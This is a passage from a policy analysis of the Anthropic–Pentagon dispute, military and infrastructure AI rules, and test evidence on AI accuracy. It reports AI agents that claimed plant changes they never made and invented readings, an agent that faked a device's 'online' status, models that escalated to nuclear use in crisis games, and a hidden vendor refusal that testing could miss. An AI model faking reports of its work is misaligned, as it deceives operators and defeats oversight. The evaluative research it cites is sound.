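| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor.

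The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and that its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unlike Lin, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's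 speech.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", must mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that openly enforcing a restriction on use was neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

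The majority responded to the lack of an off switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". This is true of every company that retrains its models, so excluding Anthropic does not reduce the risk that another supplier's update will behave badly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law stands for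 now. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### Is a vendor's control a safeguard or a vulnerability?

A vendor can limit, update or withdraw a model. This can protect users or endanger them, depending on how the vendor does it and where the model runs.

Contractual limits have little effect on a model in use. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was breaking its terms and had no technical means of enforcing them. Its two prohibitions therefore could not have stopped Claude during an operation, but they were also a weak safeguard because they relied on the Pentagon's good faith.

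A limit that the vendor trains into the model is stronger in both respects. A model trained to refuse to select human targets would refuse even on a network with no link to the vendor. It might also refuse a lawful task that resembled a forbidden one. Testers can estimate how often this happens by accident. But they could run thousands of typical requests and still miss a refusal that the vendor had hidden on purpose, if none of them triggered it.

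Updates can fix security flaws but can also change behaviour that users rely on. The sensible compromise is to keep using the old version while running the new one in shadow until it passes its tests. Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves little time for that, even though the Pentagon distrusts what vendors might put into an update.

For critical infrastructure, the vendor's most important power is the ability to withdraw the model. A copy of Claude on a classified network keeps running even if Anthropic objects to the operation, but a utility that rents a model through a vendor's cloud can lose it within minutes. A vendor that found a dangerous fault could also remove the model from every customer at once, much faster than the customers could act. A utility can therefore treat withdrawal as a safeguard if it has a working fallback. Without one, it might reasonably prefer a faulty model to none, and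 should ask for a copy it can run on site and for notice of any non-emergency withdrawal.

Customers can also lose access to a model because of a decision by their own government. When Trump announced the ban, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon needed them. A plan that covered only a vendor's decision to withdraw would not have prepared these agencies for the ban.

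With eight vendors, the Pentagon depends less on any one of them, provided it can move work between them faster than it moved work away from Anthropic. It also means one company's refusal no longer prevents much, since officials can give the task to a competitor. A use will stay off limits only if every capable vendor refuses it or the law forbids it. The Geneva experts have until late 2028 to draft rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may not be binding.

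## What assurance the rules require

The Geneva rules are at least two years away, so for now national rules mostly determine what evidence a commander or plant operator must produce. American rules are strictest for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wrote them itself and can waive much of what they require. American grid operators face mandatory security standards that do not mention AI. The European Union has a law on AI in infrastructure, but it exempts armed forces and its main duties do not start until December 2027.

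### Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

The first two reflect the argument for fielding AI quickly. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models. They should use commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may customise products or build their own where a commercial product does not suit the mission or its security needs.

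The memorandum's assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. But the memorandum sets no minimum amount of testing and no failure rate. The pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials raised the same concern about Anthropic. This requirement also means that a vendor could no longer withdraw a faulty model on its own initiative.

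Under the rules on accountability, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties. Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this wording does not rule out the legal purchases of Americans' data that worry Amodei. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

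The memorandum states a penalty for suppliers but none for agencies that field poorly tested models. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements. Outsiders have no right under the memorandum to enforce it in court.

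### What fell away with the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI and set conditions on others. Agencies could not use AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it.

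For "high-impact" uses, the framework also required an agency to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its users and monitor the system afterwards. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these minimum practices, which weakened them. Still, an official who wanted to skip a test had to request a waiver, and without the framework that official may not need permission.

Some of these practices may return. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September, which is to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, set out in a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, require high-impact uses of AI to be tested before deployment and monitored afterwards.

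### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons.

Under the directive, a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then letting the weapon find the targets itself. But people often take the directive to mean that a person must approve every shot. A former official whose office rewrote it complained in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and that such myths were holding back their development.

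The drone that searches a valley for a certain radar signal would go through five steps.

1. Officials decide whether the weapon needs a senior review. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who picks a model of tank has not. A type of radar is like a model of tank, so this drone is autonomous and needs the review.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to bystanders. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also want to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
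3. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials decide again. They verify that trained operators can understand the drone and switch it off, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that the legal review is complete.
5. Once the drone is in service, its owners watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use. They test new software to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. A substantially different algorithm or set of targets can require a new senior review.

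A drone that cannot complete an attack within its limits must break off or get input from its operator. The directive therefore limits how the weapon is used and requires evidence. The fifth step is hard to fit into Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

The directive doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the chance of unintended attacks must fall to "acceptable levels". An under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum reliability thresholds, but the directive contains none, so one panel could accept 30 trials without a failure while another requires 3,000.

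Many systems never go through senior review. A weapon that shoots down a salvo of incoming missiles under the supervision of a ship's crew does not need one. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed drones. Software such as Maven may not count as a weapon system either, and if it did, it would probably be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, because a person selects each target. The Pentagon's strictest check therefore does not cover the case of the officer who approves 100 targets at a few seconds each. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole chain of software and people that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would bring such cases closer to being covered by the rules.

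The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. That waiver leaves the directive's requirements for testing and legal review in place. However, because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive the testing requirements too.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is or whether it has ever refused a weapon. No weapon had needed the review by March 2019, and Pentagon officials have since declined to say which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

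### The deadlines of September and October 2026

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. By early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version, so the deadline appears to have passed without a replacement. The memorandum also requires an annual review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. These reviews could let testers respond to new kinds of AI, or let officials relax requirements whenever they found them inconvenient.

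Two more documents were due by 3 October. One is a joint strategy for managing AI risk and assuring AI systems, with baseline security practices for every national security agency. The other is a standard set of TEVV methods, which the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, must prepare with the director of national intelligence. Neither document appears to be public, but officials may have met the deadline, since it only required them to submit drafts to White House advisers. Some of the TEVV methods may also be classified.

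The delay matters most for the TEVV methods, because without them each service can test the same model differently and reach a different conclusion. A commander who borrows a system from another service then has to work out what passing that service's tests means. NSPM-11 also called for a plan, due by 3 September, that would include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it.

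The Pentagon has meanwhile kept issuing other AI rules. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. The guidance covers how the department uses AI to develop software, not whether a weapon or targeting model is reliable.

### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, gives the Pentagon more time than Hegseth's strategy does. A team drawn from across the department has until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to have the department's major AI systems assessed. A system fielded under the 30-day rule in early 2026 could be in use for almost two years before the assessment is due. The act also orders a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such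 as tampering with a model's training data, and requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's senior review.

The Senate's first draft of the 2027 act would have gone much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the directive's review process into law and define what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

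Most of these provisions allow AI within limits, and the nuclear clause prohibits one use. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and Liang reads it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work, in a year when the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. It would also have the Pentagon study whether troops who use AI are losing essential skills.

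NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill still does not specify in detail what counts as human judgment. A button that stops the weapon satisfies the text whether or not the operator has time to press it. But putting the tests into statute would protect them from the Barrier Removal Board, and incident reports would give Congress evidence where it now has to rely on trust.

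The House version, which passed on 22 July, left more to the Pentagon. Under the House committee's text, as Liang describes it, the department would have to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the 2027 act on 8 December. The House released a version the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled everything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. None of the June provisions is binding until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

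### American infrastructure

No general American law requires a private utility to show that an AI model is reliable before depending on it. Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity mostly offers utilities help. Its instructions are to federal agencies, so it does not oblige a private utility to test a model. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

Federal agencies that run infrastructure themselves must follow stricter rules. The budget office's 2025 memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves a safety-critical function in critical infrastructure. An agency that wanted AI to help control a dam would have to test it first, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. If the system did not meet these requirements and had no waiver, the agency would have to stop using it.

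Companies that own or operate the main electricity grid must follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by a federal regulator. NERC's security standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that adjusts power flows in real time would be covered, while one that forecasts demand for next month would not. The operator must control who can access the computer, keep a record of its software, vet suppliers and practise recovering from an attack. In the most important control centres, staff must generally test a software change before they install it on live equipment.

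These requirements are enforced through audits and fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. They cover attacks and careless changes but not the quality of a model's advice, so a utility could pass an audit with a well-protected model that gives bad advice. Other NERC standards partly fill this gap by requiring operators to keep the grid within safe limits whatever tools they use. This gives operators a reason to check the model, but nobody has to review evidence about it before it is used.

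Water utilities have to demonstrate even less. Since 2018, American water systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. The law sets no standard for AI dosing models. A town could follow every federal rule on waterworks security without knowing how often its model is wrong.

In 2026 NIST began work on more specific guidance, a critical infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a general guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks, and a profile adapts it to one field. The new profile could give utilities a common list of evidence to request from vendors, which would help small utilities most. Like the framework, it would be voluntary unless regulators or contracts required it.

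### The EU's high-risk class

Among rules for ordinary infrastructure, the EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring proof before reliance. Its high-risk class includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity are excluded. A model that only forecasts demand would usually fall outside the class. A model that sets the chlorine dose is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people, but the Act's explanatory text describes safety components as protective parts that the plant does not need in order to function.

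The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document how the system works, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must keep logs and allow people to oversee it. The utility must follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign trained staff to oversee it. If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the maker must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it.

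The Act is weaker than this list suggests because makers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance and do not need an outside body to examine the evidence before sale, as many medical devices do. The requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is also open to dispute until technical standards define it. National authorities can demand the documents later, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

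These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the standards and other support were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A utility that buys a model in 2027 may therefore run it for years without the evidence that a buyer in 2028 would get.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's logistics model is later used to schedule repairs for a civilian railway, it loses that exemption. For targeting software, EU members rely on their own rules and the laws of war.

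### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, November 2024), covers more kinds of military AI than the American directive. It applies to AI across defence, including planning assistants as well as weapons. Teams have to consider ethical and safety risks from the first plans until the system is retired. They must gather evidence that the system works for its intended use, and refer the riskiest cases to more senior officials. Each major defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for AI.

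British defence has also long required safety cases. JSP 936 therefore comes closer than NSPM-11 to requiring proof before reliance, and it covers software like Maven, which falls outside the American senior review. But it sets no general numerical threshold, and the ministry still judges its own systems. A determined minister could accept a weak safety case, much as an American deputy secretary can waive a review.

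NATO has fewer rules to enforce. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for military AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. It has since worked on common ways to test and certify AI, but each member remains responsible for its own forces. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters six months after setting out the requirement, and presented that speed as an achievement. An officer there may receive a target proposed by software under one country's rules and pass it to aircrew who are bound by another's.

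| Rule | Who must comply | Evidence demanded | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Rigorous testing, with no set threshold | The agencies, with some White House review | Suppliers can lose contracts |
| Directive 3000.09 | US armed forces, for weapons | Realistic tests and legal review; senior approval for many autonomous weapons | Pentagon testers and three senior officials | The weapon cannot enter service without any approval it needs |
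| 2026 defence authorisation act | The Pentagon | Assessments of major AI systems by January 2028 | A Pentagon team, with oversight by Congress | No specific fine |
| NERC security standards | Owners and operators of the main US grid | Records of access, software changes, suppliers and recovery exercises | NERC and regional bodies, under a federal regulator | Over $1 million per violation per day |
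| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Makers and users of AI safety components | Risk management, documents, logs, accuracy and human oversight | The maker first, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| JSP 936 | Britain's Ministry of Defence | Risk assessments and evidence that the AI suits its use | Officials inside the ministry | No fine; officials can withhold approval |
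| NATO's principles | Member states, as a political commitment | No common threshold | Each member | None |

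## Are the systems accurate enough for these jobs?

Most of the rules require "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficient confidence" without setting a number, so buyers have to judge from test results. In published tests, AI does well at well-defined tasks with clean data, sometimes much better than people. There is far less evidence on rare events, bad weather and live operations, where mistakes have the worst consequences.

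### Why most intrusion alarms are false

Suppose a utility's security software examines a million events a day, such as logins and commands to pumps, and ten of them are hostile. The software detects 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

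If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the utility needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to find those ten events.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), when most people thought detection rates mattered more. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. The table shows what would help in this example.

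| Change | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The software detects every hostile event | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| It watches only 10,000 events that can alter equipment, including all ten hostile ones | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| A second, independent detector with the same error rates must agree | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

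The last row is optimistic, because two detectors trained on the same traffic will probably both raise a false alarm when an engineer logs in at 3 a.m. to fix a pump.

Engineers can also accept less detection in exchange for fewer false alarms, because an intruder usually has to take several steps. If a stricter setting caught half of the ten hostile events and raised ten false alarms a day, one alarm in three would be real. If the ten events belonged to one intrusion, and the software had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 intrusions.

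### Detection in control systems

Control networks are more repetitive than office networks, so unusual activity should stand out more. Researchers mostly test this on recordings. A popular one, SWaT, comes from a small working water treatment plant at a Singapore university. Engineers ran the plant normally for seven days and then attacked it 36 times over four days. Inoue and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on the normal days. It flagged 68% of the seconds in which an attack was under way, and 98% of the seconds it flagged fell during attacks.

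The 98% figure depends on how often the plant was under attack, which was about 12% of the time in the test recording. Those figures imply that the network also flagged about 0.16% of normal seconds, or roughly 140 seconds on every day without an attack. Many of those seconds would be grouped into fewer alarms, but at a plant attacked once in five years, nearly all the alarms would still be false.

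Some later results look better because of how researchers score them. Under a common method called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single second of an attack gets credit for the whole attack. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) found that random guesses scored this way could beat leading methods. A utility would learn more by measuring how many false alarms the software raises each day at its own plant and how long it takes to detect a staged attack.

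### Language models as plant and grid operators

Language models do best at engineering calculations with a definite answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) set AI agents 41 tasks, such as sizing a cable or calculating the current in a short circuit, and used a program to recheck the physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to all 41 fresh cases, 40 of them perfect. In a separate comparison, cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending partly on the software that ran them. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small. The cases were tiny, though, and no agent had to use professional grid software. The scoring program also wrongly rejected the correct location of a fault, which three agents had agreed on.

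GPT-5.5 did much worse when it had to decide what to investigate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the 20 most damaging pairs of line failures on a small standard grid. Each agent could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, with large differences between versions of the grid. A simple rule that tries the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. The agents had that rule among their tools, so GPT-5.5 would have done better by following it. The test ignored voltage problems, which real operators must consider. Both studies date from June 2026, and newer models may well do better.

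Agents can also keep a faulty plant running, at least in simulation. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant in 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at a cost of $399,000. Three small language models, with each proposed action checked, cut the number of stops to between five and eight. In four scenarios the researchers found no single action that would have kept the plant running, so five stops may be close to the best possible for an agent that makes one change at a time.

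The type of check made a large difference for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped 13 times with no check on the model's actions, 7 times when fixed rules screened them, and 15 times when a language model judged them. Using a poor judge can therefore be worse than having no check. The study doesn't establish that agents are better than people, because it compared them with an empty control room, and trained operators would also have responded to the alarms.

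Tests on real equipment are rarer. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings at a Korean plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents had to raise the chamber's temperature or humidity slightly, and they reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. A safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of the refusals were for settings the agents were not allowed to change, but the researchers had deliberately not told them which one they could use.

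More worrying, agents in at least four runs reported changes they had not made. One issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and invented readings to confirm four of them. A safety layer cannot catch false reports because it checks the agent's commands, not what the agent tells the operator. The task was also slow and fairly harmless, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would cope with an emergency.

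Joo and Kim also found that adding a written description of a plant's equipment and past lessons to the prompt raised the share of trials in which agents avoided the most tempting mistake from about 60% to 80%. Agents seldom used lessons left in a searchable journal, and called the search tool in only four of 80 diagnosis trials. A utility that only connects an agent to its maintenance records may therefore gain less than it expects.

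### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. After DASH-1, in April, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

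The DASH-2 experiment in July was about choosing the right weapon for each target, and officials described the results differently. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools took less than ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, from the team that led the experiment, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans would work. For example, a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor may not detect the target, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

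Both accounts could be true, since people also propose bad plans. But equal accuracy is less reassuring when a machine produces so many more options. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones, and a crew would have about three minutes per problem to find a good one. Officials say one adjustment would have raised that rate above 90%, but this is a projection made after the test.

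DASH-3, held in September with American, Canadian and British operators, produced the best result for AI. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its courses of action were viable.

The gap is large, but the test favoured the machine in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of them were trained for air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval problems. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand. The 97% is also the best score among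 several tools, and neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans judged.

DASH-3 was also a poor test of the cloud problem from DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead manually announced events such as an airfield closure. Producing these plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant called some outputs "about 80% solutions", which suggests even useful plans needed more work.

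Reports on the 2026 follow-ups contain less about accuracy. In May, an Air Force captain said that AI let a team finish five or six tasks an hour instead of one, according to the Taiwanese news report *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (商傳媒, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on operator workload but gives no error rates. A year after DASH-3, outsiders cannot tell whether its 97% figure would hold in more realistic conditions.

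### Finding targets in snow and from new angles

The best-known figures on target recognition come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven's developers have since had almost three years to improve it, so these figures don't show how well it worked in Iran. Comparable figures for the current version do not appear to be public.

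A change of viewpoint can reduce accuracy as much as snow can. In 2021, Defense One described an experimental Air Force tool that had been trained to find a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was 90%. People can also deliberately change how they appear to a detector. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes eight US Marines who all got past a detector trained on people walking. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

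Base rates matter in identifying targets as well as in detecting intruders. Suppose recognition software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. If it finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes one in every 1,000 other vehicles for a launcher, it will mark 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. It would classify over 99.8% of all the vehicles correctly, yet most of those it marked would not be launchers.

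### Distribution shift, drift and misleading averages

Distribution shift occurs when a system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Drift is gradual distribution shift, which can happen as a river warms or a pump wears.

An average can hide how far accuracy will fall. Suppose recognition software is right on 95% of desert images and 30% of snow images, and 90% of the test images show desert. Its average score is

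(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 88.5%.

A unit using the software in the Arctic will get 30% accuracy. Averages also hide rare but serious failures. A demand forecast that is wrong by 2% on 364 days and by 20% on the coldest day has an average error of only 2.05%, but the grid may run short of power that day.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, found something similar when they tested nine models on power cuts in a house with simulated devices. One of the best, Qwen3.8-27b, repaired 94% of faulty devices once the power returned, but during the outage it met only 84% of the demand from critical devices, which could include breathing machines. The researchers then used a program to improve its instructions. The model saved more battery power but met only 62% of critical demand, a decline that its unchanged 94% repair rate did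 not reveal.

Other agents in the test made mistakes that would barely affect an average score. One switched off a fridge labelled as critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it changed the plug's status to "online" and cited that status as proof of the repair. Falsely marking a medical device as online in the same way could be dangerous.

Engineers can detect some shift by comparing new inputs with the training data, even without knowing the right answers. A waterworks could return to manual dosing when the river is colder than any temperature in that data. To learn whether accuracy has fallen, staff need to know what happened, such as whether the pump failed. Plant staff usually find this out eventually, but a targeting cell may never learn whether its system was right.

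### Language models in crisis simulations

Advice in a crisis rarely has an agreed right answer, so researchers study how language models behave instead of scoring their accuracy. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but often differed on particular actions.

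Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not become reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. The study had no human players for comparison, and the models may have treated the crises as games. The results are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they suggest that greater capability does not automatically make a model more restrained.

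### Old and new hallucination figures

Arguments about military AI often rely on outdated hallucination rates. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry cited HalluLens, an April 2025 test in which models had to answer short factual questions from memory and gave false answers to 27–85% of them. The tools in DASH-3 worked from a briefing pack of about 20 pages, and the Air Force observed no hallucinations.

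Joo and Kim's plant provides more recent figures. In runs with GLM-5.2, a large open model, 24–68% of the factual claims had no support in what the agent had just been told or looked up. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 4–19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but the other judge gave very similar scores. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these rates are not comparable with those from HalluLens.

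Much of the difference came from whether the model read the plant's data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in every turn, while GLM-5.2 often made claims without checking. When the researchers included current readings in each prompt and prompted GLM-5.2 again whenever it had not used a tool, its unsupported claims fell from 47–59% to 31–38%. Operators can therefore reduce these errors without waiting for a better model, but even a 4% rate is too high for a log that the next shift will rely on.

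### What the four positions can claim, and what is missing

AI already drafts plans much faster than people, and DASH-3 found no loss of quality under its conditions. These findings support fielding it quickly, but they don't show that it will do as well in combat. People who want proof first are right that the published tests leave out the hardest conditions, but wrong to present Maven's 2024 scores or HalluLens as descriptions of current systems.

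The plant tests support bounded use more than the other positions, because fixed rules reduced the weakest model's failures and a safety layer blocked commands that the agents had no authority to give. Advocates of bounded use still need to explain how they would deal with false reports. The accuracy figures give little support to people who would permanently rule out some uses, because their argument is based on responsibility and law.

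Utilities could collect the missing data by running detectors in shadow mode for a year and recording every alarm, whether staff confirmed it, and the weather and state of the plant at the time. Real attacks are too rare to measure how often the detectors catch them, so testers would also have to stage attacks without warning the analysts.

The Pentagon could start by having independent analysts recheck a random sample of its images from the campaign against Iran, including images in which Maven marked nothing. They could report misses and false detections separately for each kind of terrain and weather. Other analysts could label the same images under normal time pressure to provide the missing human error rate. For planning tools, the Air Force could repeat DASH-3 with crews doing their usual jobs, uncleaned data and real weather, then publish every tool's score.

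## Can people catch the errors at operational speed?

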